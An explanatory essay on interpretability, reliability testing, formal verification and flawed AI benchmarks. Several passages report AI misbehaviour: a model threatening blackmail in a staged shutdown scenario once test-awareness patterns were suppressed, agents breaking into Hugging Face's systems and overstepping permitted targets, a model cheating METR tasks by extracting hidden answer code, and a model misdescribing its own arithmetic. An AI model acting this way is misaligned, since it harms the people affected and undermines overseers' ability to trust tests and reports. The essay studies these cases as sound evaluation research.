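The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other people had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed it through a microscope and traced its wiring. From this they built a simulation that shows the state of each of its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, at every moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run the opening seconds of three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

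Neuroscientists often study a brain region by finding out what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture. For 1,560 of the transistors, the damage stopped all three games, and for 1,565 it stopped none. It stopped two games for 200 transistors and only one game for 186. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

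Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program may use. Suppose a certain transistor matters only when the chip subtracts, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Of the three games, breaking the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a tax program that subtracts. The experiment shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

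Other methods gave equally orderly results. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the transistors the researchers examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, which were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This was a real discovery, but it does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

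A computer science student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that adds or subtracts them, stores the result, and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods produced this description, even though Jonas and Kording had perfect data and could do any experiment they liked.

So these methods can produce tidy results without producing understanding, and more data would not have fixed that. Jonas and Kording blame the approach, and someone using a different one might still work out the chip from its behaviour. The two could have learned more by making the chip repeat a single operation while they broke transistors, and people who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether neural networks can be understood, since it tested the methods on a chip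 that engineers had deliberately divided into modules.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks trained networks are a better place to test these methods than a microprocessor, because they are more like brains and researchers can still observe and alter every part. She also sees an advantage in nobody knowing the right answer in advance, since people who know it may steer their analysis towards it without noticing. Without a known answer, researchers need another way to check an interpretation, and Lindsay proposes using it to predict the results of new experiments. The feeling of having understood is not a good check, because a wrong explanation can be just as satisfying.

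### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) achieved one of the clearest early successes by that standard in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they worked out how a small transformer adds whole numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again after a full turn. For example, 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had one layer with 512 neurons, and the researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

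To follow its method, picture the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w is one 113th of a full turn. To add two numbers, one adds their angles, and the wrapping round takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give its horizontal and vertical position on the circle. It then combines them according to two formulas from school trigonometry:

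cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

The numbers 60 and 70 are at 191.2 and 223.0 degrees. The product of the cosines of these angles is 0.7174 and the product of their sines is 0.1319, so the first formula gives 0.5855. The number 17 is at 54.2 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is also 0.5855.

To turn this position into an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. With a single circle the margin would be tiny, since 18 would score 0.998 when the answer is 17. The network therefore uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart instead of one, and adds the scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

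Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activity. That alone would have been weak evidence, since the chip had rhythms too. So they tested the idea by changing the network:

- They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas. The loss rose by only 3 percent, and the accuracy did not change.
- They broke the network's output down into waves and deleted those belonging to any one of the five circles, which made the loss much worse. Deleting all the waves that belonged to none of the five cut the loss by 70 percent.
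- They removed from the neurons' activity the ten patterns that carry the cosines and sines. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

These results are much stronger than those from the broken transistors. Jonas and Kording's experiment showed only that a part mattered, whereas Nanda and colleagues had a formula for identifying which parts mattered and what could replace them. The account is incomplete because the other 79 neurons do not fit a single wave as well. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the findings for 113 and extended them to other operations, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses why training finds these waves.

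Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain grokking, the late jump in performance on new examples. This network made the jump after about 10,000 passes through its training data, and its test results showed no progress for most of that time. The researchers measured how well the network did with only the five circles and how much worse it did without them. They found that the circular method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The test results improved only when the network lost the answers it had memorised. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and the memorised answers needed larger weights than the circles did.

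The researchers could not have used this to predict when the network would switch and improve. They knew which circles to look for only because they had already studied the finished network.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They called the angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between the two inputs.

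On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and 1 + 3 = 4. The midpoint between 12 and 4 also lies towards 2, though nearer the centre, and 12 + 4 is also 4 on a clock. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2, and their sum is again 4. All pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

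The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the same as the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network is likely to get those pairs wrong. It compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

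Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles. With only its main circle, a Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and none when the two inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right. Before the researchers removed anything, both networks had answered all 3,481 possible sums correctly, so nobody could have told them apart by testing their answers. The two small networks for the pair of switches also gave identical answers until somebody fitted dimmers.

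The Clock and the Pizza came from similar training recipes that differed mainly in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information passes from one position in the input to another. Zhong and colleagues fixed attention in some networks and let it vary in others. The Clock has to multiply numbers, which attention makes easier, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. Two ordinary neurons can produce an absolute value if one passes on x when x is positive, the other passes on −x when x is negative, and the network adds the results. As the researchers turned attention up, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. So the researchers could partly predict which mechanism a recipe would produce.

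Many of their networks used neither method. By a strict measure, only 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12 percent of those with two, three or four layers did. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left most of those mechanisms for later work, even though a programmer can solve the task itself in one line of code.

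*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that the apparently different solutions are versions of one more abstract method. Both views may be right, because networks can share a method in outline and still carry it out differently. But somebody who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know how that network carries out the method.

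### How a language model does a sum

Language models are far larger, and most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't easily tell what each one does. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic addressed this by training a second network to imitate the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. The second network has many more parts, called features, and most of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features affected which on the way to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

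They used this method to see how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this mismatch to the way people invent explanations of their own behaviour. The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to describe addition from people's writing, but learned to add by whatever means lowered its error. Whatever the reason, a chatbot's description of its own method is not good evidence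 of its mechanism.

The researchers estimated that their tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. A successful trace explains the answer to only one prompt, and it partly describes the second network rather than the original, because the second network copies the first imperfectly. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

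### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks easier to understand during training, instead of relying on analysis afterward. They trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task.

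In one task, the network had to close a quoted piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. It needed only a few connections to do this. One neuron responded to any quotation mark, another responded differently to the two kinds, and attention carried this information from the opening mark to the place where the closing mark belonged. This circuit still did the task when the rest of the network was removed, and the network failed at the task when the circuit was removed.

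Another circuit helped decide how many brackets the network should write to close a list. It averaged over the preceding text rather than counting the open brackets as a person would. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average, so the network might close too few brackets. Their test confirmed that it did.

A network of this kind needs roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability, and the ones Gao and colleagues studied were tiny compared with chatbots. Their work shows that a language model can have readable parts if its developers train it to have them, but not that ordinary models do the same tasks in the same way or that anyone could afford to train a useful chatbot like this.

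### Words that a model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the patterns of activity inside a model that make it more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later on. They did not try to trace every step.

At each layer, a language model represents each point in a text as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in any of these numbers would change the numbers in the last layer, and averaged the results over a thousand sample texts. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian, so they named their method the Jacobian lens. To use it, they multiply the numbers at a layer by the averaged table and feed the result into the model's normal output step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are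 those that the numbers at that layer would, on average, lead the model to write.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6.

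This is better evidence than a broken transistor, because the researchers knew what the new answer should be. Damaging a part may stop a system from working for many reasons, but very few accidental changes would turn 8 into 6. In another experiment, they swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency, and each answer changed to the right one for China.

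Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether other parts of a model's activity would have worked as well. They split the pattern that represents a concept, such as a particular sport, into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically made up only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variance. They then adjusted both parts to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the readable part and 5 percent with the remainder.

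When researchers removed the strongest readable patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and could still find facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems dropped almost to zero. Independent evidence is also starting to appear. In the published commentary on the work, Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113 and now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicates some of the findings on another model.

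The lens can read only concepts that match a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also shows intermediate results but not how the model reached them. When the researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the lens and then "seven", but the lens could not show how the network squares a number. Similarly, an engineer who could read the numbers stored in a processor would see each result but not the circuit that produced it.

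### How much of the mechanism is worth recovering?

Researchers in the field disagree about how far to take this work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, lists many difficulties. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, they sometimes present a plausible interpretation as a finding without testing it properly, and their methods of dividing a network into parts leave a good deal out. OpenAI researchers had already measured this loss in GPT-4. When they replaced the activity at one point in the model with a reconstruction made from 16 million features, it did only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

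Sharkey and colleagues treat these as problems for the field to solve. In March 2025, however, the team at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built from features were worse at identifying harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler detector that researchers train directly on labelled examples. The team decided to give work on such features a lower priority. That December, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now preferred to start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure whether it helped.

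Leo Gao replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Programmers can find the cause of a fault if they understand the program, but otherwise they can only try changes until the fault seems to go away. He also expected real understanding to remain useful as models change, and cited his team's sparse networks as a sign of progress. Lindsay had earlier addressed a more basic worry, shared by Lillicrap and Kording, that no short explanation of a trained network exists. She accepted that a satisfying explanation isn't guaranteed, but thought it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights.

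DeepMind's result is good evidence that a simple detector may be enough when people know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. It is weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought of yet, because nobody can label examples of those. The lens has an advantage there because it can bring up words that the researchers weren't looking for. But the lens also supports the pragmatists' case, because Gurnee and colleagues learned something useful without recovering the whole mechanism. The dispute is mostly about how best to use researchers' time, and neither side has shown that full recovery is possible or impossible for a large model.

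### What can people do with a recovered mechanism?

Lillicrap and Kording's test of understanding was whether people could write down a network's solution directly, without training. People can now do this for modular addition, so they have generative understanding of a neural network, though one with no practical use. Someone who knows the method could choose a few circles, fill in the cosines and sines, and produce a network that adds modulo 127 without training it. They could also predict which sums it would do worst on if they used the Pizza method with too few circles.

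People can at most edit a language model. They can change "spider" to "ant" inside the model and predict that it will give 6 as the number of legs. But the edit works only because training has already produced the billions of weights that turn "ant" into 6, and nobody could write those weights by hand.

Partial knowledge of the mechanism can still reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. Anthropic describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, and this model never did. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good results may therefore have depended partly on signs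 that the scenario was a test, which could not be seen from the test score alone. However, suppressing the patterns could also have affected something else that had kept the model from blackmail.

Finding nothing suspicious with the lens is much less informative. When a model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in some form that the swap did not change. Finding no sign of deception with the lens therefore doesn't rule deception out, especially as the patterns the lens can read account for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

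## What can measuring a system's performance establish?

Nobody has worked out the whole mechanism of a large network, so people deciding whether to use one rely mainly on tests. Arithmetic partly determines how much they can learn from those tests, and the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot, an autopilot or a box of fuses.

### How many successes in a row?

Suppose a hospital tests a scan-reading program on 100 scans, and it reads every one correctly. The program may still make mistakes. A program that misreads one scan in a hundred has a 99 percent chance of reading any given scan correctly, so its chance of reading 100 in a row correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. The perfect result therefore doesn't rule out a 1 percent error rate.

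If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, its chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 percent, the exact answer is 299 scans without a mistake, and for one in a thousand it is about 3,000. If the program makes one mistake, the hospital needs about 4.7/p scans instead.

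The 95 percent means that a program with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. We can't conclude that a program that passes is 95 percent likely to be good, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of cases. The most commonly quoted requirement for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. The requirement is less extravagant than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

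*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers ways to shorten the wait. Software does not wear out, and a faulty program usually gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same input, but its failures can be treated as random because inputs arrive unpredictably. For a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, the paper calculates that a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a system has to respond once a day and a tester can check each response in a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years, but a flight-control computer typically handles ten or more inputs every second.

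Testers can also fix each fault as they find it and predict how the program's reliability will improve. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, it had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that show up most often, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

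### Three programs and a vote

Engineers often make hardware reliable by installing several copies of a part, and they have tried something similar with software. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. If each program errs on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two of them will err together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure an error rate of one in a million, so they seem able to establish the much smaller rate by multiplication.

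But the errors are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is likely to cause another's to fail. Measuring how often two programs fail together takes as long as testing the whole system would.

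*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a partial solution that John Rushby and Littlewood found. An engineer pairs a complicated main system with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on at most one demand in a thousand, and assessors put the chance that the backup contains any fault at one in a thousand. Then the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. The assessors can multiply the two numbers because the second is the chance that the backup has a fault, not how often it fails. Before they can use this formula, they have to know how the engineer put the system together and be able to examine the backup's design.

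### What the tester already believes

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect of a program after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They show that, for an observer who begins in a certain kind of complete ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After lasting 1,000 hours of testing, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000, and about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. An observer who expects it to last a million hours after testing it for a thousand must have believed before the test that it would last close to a million.

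That belief needs a scientific basis. An engineer who expects a bridge to stand for a century relies on the theory of steel, a simple design, a margin of strength beyond the expected load, and similar bridges that have lasted, rather than on a century of watching it. So generative understanding enters this calculation before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini thought such support was usually much weaker for software. A developer's past success also adds less than one might hope. If a method has produced ten excellent systems in ten attempts, an observer who started out ignorant should still give the eleventh about a one in twelve chance of falling short.

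A system that never fails in a test may still fail in use, as a recent test of OpenAI's models illustrates. In July 2026, agents built on these models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. This is a large improvement unless there were very few cases. But zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3 percent. Even at 0.3 percent, the model would overstep about 3,000 times in a million such tasks.

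### Tests have to resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in use. If the hospital tested the program only on adults, its 299 correct readings are evidence only of how accurately it reads adults' scans. Testing more adults would narrow that estimate but would not show how accurately the program reads children's scans.

Testing a beam under one load often tells an engineer how it will perform under others. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, and one that passes under more load than it will ever carry has a margin of safety. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software does not allow this inference. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, not because some quantity is too large, so a tester can't devise a harder test that covers all the easier cases. They add that nobody could test a program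 in one setting and calculate its reliability in another, since nobody knew how to measure the difference between the settings.

Neural networks present the same difficulty. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer, so a classifier that reads one scan correctly may misread a nearly identical one. Even assuming that a system behaves similarly in cases between two tested ones therefore means assuming something about how it works. Engineers can safely make that assumption about beams because they know how beams work.

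### Proof in place of sampling

In formal verification, an engineer proves that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range. A person can do this by hand for the designed two-switch network once the client has fitted dimmers. For dimmer settings x and y, the first neuron gives x + y, the second gives the amount by which that sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, and the output is the first minus twice the second. Suppose the client needs to know that the output never exceeds 1.

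If x + y is at most 1, the second neuron gives zero, so the output is x + y, which is at most 1. If x + y is more than 1, the output is x + y − 2(x + y − 1) = 2 − (x + y), which is less than 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many dimmer settings, so we can know without testing any of them that the output never exceeds 1.

The proof works because each such neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, and once one knows which neurons do which, the rest is linear arithmetic. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

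*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks of that size. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then replaced it with 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

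To prove a property, the researchers' program searches for an input that would violate it. It treats the network's arithmetic as a set of equations and adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems. It lets neurons temporarily break the rule about negative numbers, then corrects them one at a time. If it has to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into the two cases for that neuron. It also keeps calculating limits on each value, which often show which case applies without a split. After the program had split on about a tenth of the neurons, these limits often determined the case for all the others.

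The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a stated range of situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. Proving one version of this property took about eleven minutes per network. Another property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and slower. The program proved this for 41 networks in a total of four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four. By comparison, engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had failed in none of them, by the 3/p rule these tests would have shown only that its failure rate was below two in a million for encounters like the simulated ones.

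The search also found violations. One network gave advice that disagreed with the original table when the two aircraft were far apart vertically, and Katz and colleagues expected its developers to retrain it. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was far away, which the researchers had specified should never happen. These networks tended to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable and the specification was wrong.

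### Limits of a proof

A proof depends on someone having specified the right property, and it covers only a mathematical description of the system. A faulty sensor can report the wrong distance to a network that handles every distance correctly, and a proof that the network's advice is consistent doesn't establish that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision.

Rounding is a further weakness. Computers usually keep only a fixed number of digits. In a common format with about seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0 instead of 1. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating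 Point Numerical Error*, by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, later showed that such errors can matter in practice. A different verification program had certified that no sufficiently small change to certain pictures would alter an image classifier's answer, but Jia and Rinard found changes within that limit that did. The ACAS Xu results are still far stronger evidence than any feasible number of simulated flights, but they fall a little short of mathematical certainty.

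Verification programs have improved greatly since 2017. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the ACAS Xu method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Other programs, such as α,β-CROWN, can verify image classifiers with millions of weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. They usually prove that small changes to a particular picture leave the answer unchanged. The range of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues ran out of time on one 300-neuron network partly because the property covered so many situations. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a full-sized chatbot, which has billions of weights.

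Better verification programs would still need a specification. An engineer can write the rule "never advise 'clear of conflict' when the other aircraft is straight ahead" as a set of inequalities, but nobody can write "this picture shows a cat" that way, so researchers instead prove that small changes to a picture leave the network's answer the same. This property is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a network that calls every picture a cat also has it.

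Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. This is one way someone who knows how to build a system can make it easier to judge. The ACAS Xu networks suited verification because they were small, took only five numbers as input and used a simple kind of neuron.

A proof of this kind does not explain how the network works. The verification program used every weight, but nobody had to know what any neuron contributes. Katz and colleagues wrote that the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible to people, and they offered automatic proof as a remedy. Someone with the proof knows that the network never gives a certain kind of advice but may not know why, and has to run the program again if a developer changes the weights.

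### A coding benchmark with faulty tests

No verification program can yet prove that a chatbot writes good software, so developers use benchmarks. The arithmetic of testing applies to benchmarks too, but it can only show how often a system gives the answer marked correct, not whether that answer is right or whether the score measures what its name suggests.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for programming. It contains 500 bugs that people reported and fixed in public software projects. A model gets the bug report and the old code, and writes a fix. It succeeds if the fixed code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each.

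OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One problem was to change a program that draws diagrams, and the tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

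The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved only the others would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so it would have been mostly wrong to treat the remaining 19 points as a measure of what models could not yet do.

Scores were also too high because the problems and their solutions are public, and models had been trained on some of them. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short piece of one problem's description, the model reproduced the exact fix. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details of some solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Those are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months. Some of the 31 solutions may not have come from memory, but in one of them the model's written reasoning mentioned when the software's developers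 had added a setting that the hidden tests required and the problem did not explain.

OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, because it sells the models they rank, but it published examples of the faulty tests, which other programmers can check.

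### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two headline scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

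The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 with the other. At the setting where it scored 99.9 percent with the other harness, it scored 54.8 with the standard one. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2 with the standard harness and 96.7 with the other.

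OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, with its weights unchanged, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its record. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again before the next one.

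Which score to use depends on the purpose. Comparing models from different companies requires the same harness for all of them, which is why the standard one exists. The other score is more useful for judging how Astra will perform in a product that keeps its reasoning. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9 percent circulated beside Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made this comparison itself. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement.

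The high score establishes that Astra and its harness can learn games like those in the benchmark with fewer actions than a typical person. ARC Prize notes that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, even though "AGI" is in the benchmark's name.

### Eleven hours or 270?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for each one, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

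METR normally counts those attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5 to 40 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, about 24 times the first estimate for the same runs of the same model.

Each choice makes sense for a different purpose. A company that wants software written properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might not, although finding an answer key doesn't show that a model could have done the work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so that choice isn't neutral either. There were few long tasks to begin with. An earlier post by METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more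 out of 228, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five are at least sixteen hours long.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

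Thompson encountered a milder version of this problem when searching for a tone-detecting circuit, because small measurement quirks gave credit to circuits that merely passed their input through. A model can get an undeserved score in many more ways. METR can exclude only the cheating it detects, and detecting it requires someone to examine how the model reached its answer.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

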